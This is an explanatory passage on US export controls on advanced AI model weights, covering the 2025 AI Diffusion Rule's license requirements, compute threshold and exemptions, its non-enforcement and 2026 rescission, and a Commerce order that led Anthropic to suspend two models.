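Chip controls limit what China can do with a model after copying it. The Biden administration also put controls on the models themselves in its last week, in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" means that a model has both civilian and military uses.

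The license requirement covered exports to any country of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could receive weights without a license if they stored them outside China and other restricted countries, in facilities that met security standards. Officials would deny licenses by default for everyone else. The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips.

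The rule exempted models with published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one, so the threshold could rise as open models improved. Perkins Coie estimated that the initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, so the rule covered no existing model when it came out.

A license requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief, who would be breaking the law anyway. The security standards might have made theft harder, but only for copies that companies kept abroad under the exemption. The requirement also did nothing about distillation.

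On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. A year later Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. It also noted that the original rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the rule on November 19, 2026, removing the control on weights while tightening the controls on rented chips.

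The Commerce Department has also restricted models directly. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. An order like this can stop distillation while it lasts, but this one also cut off every legitimate user.
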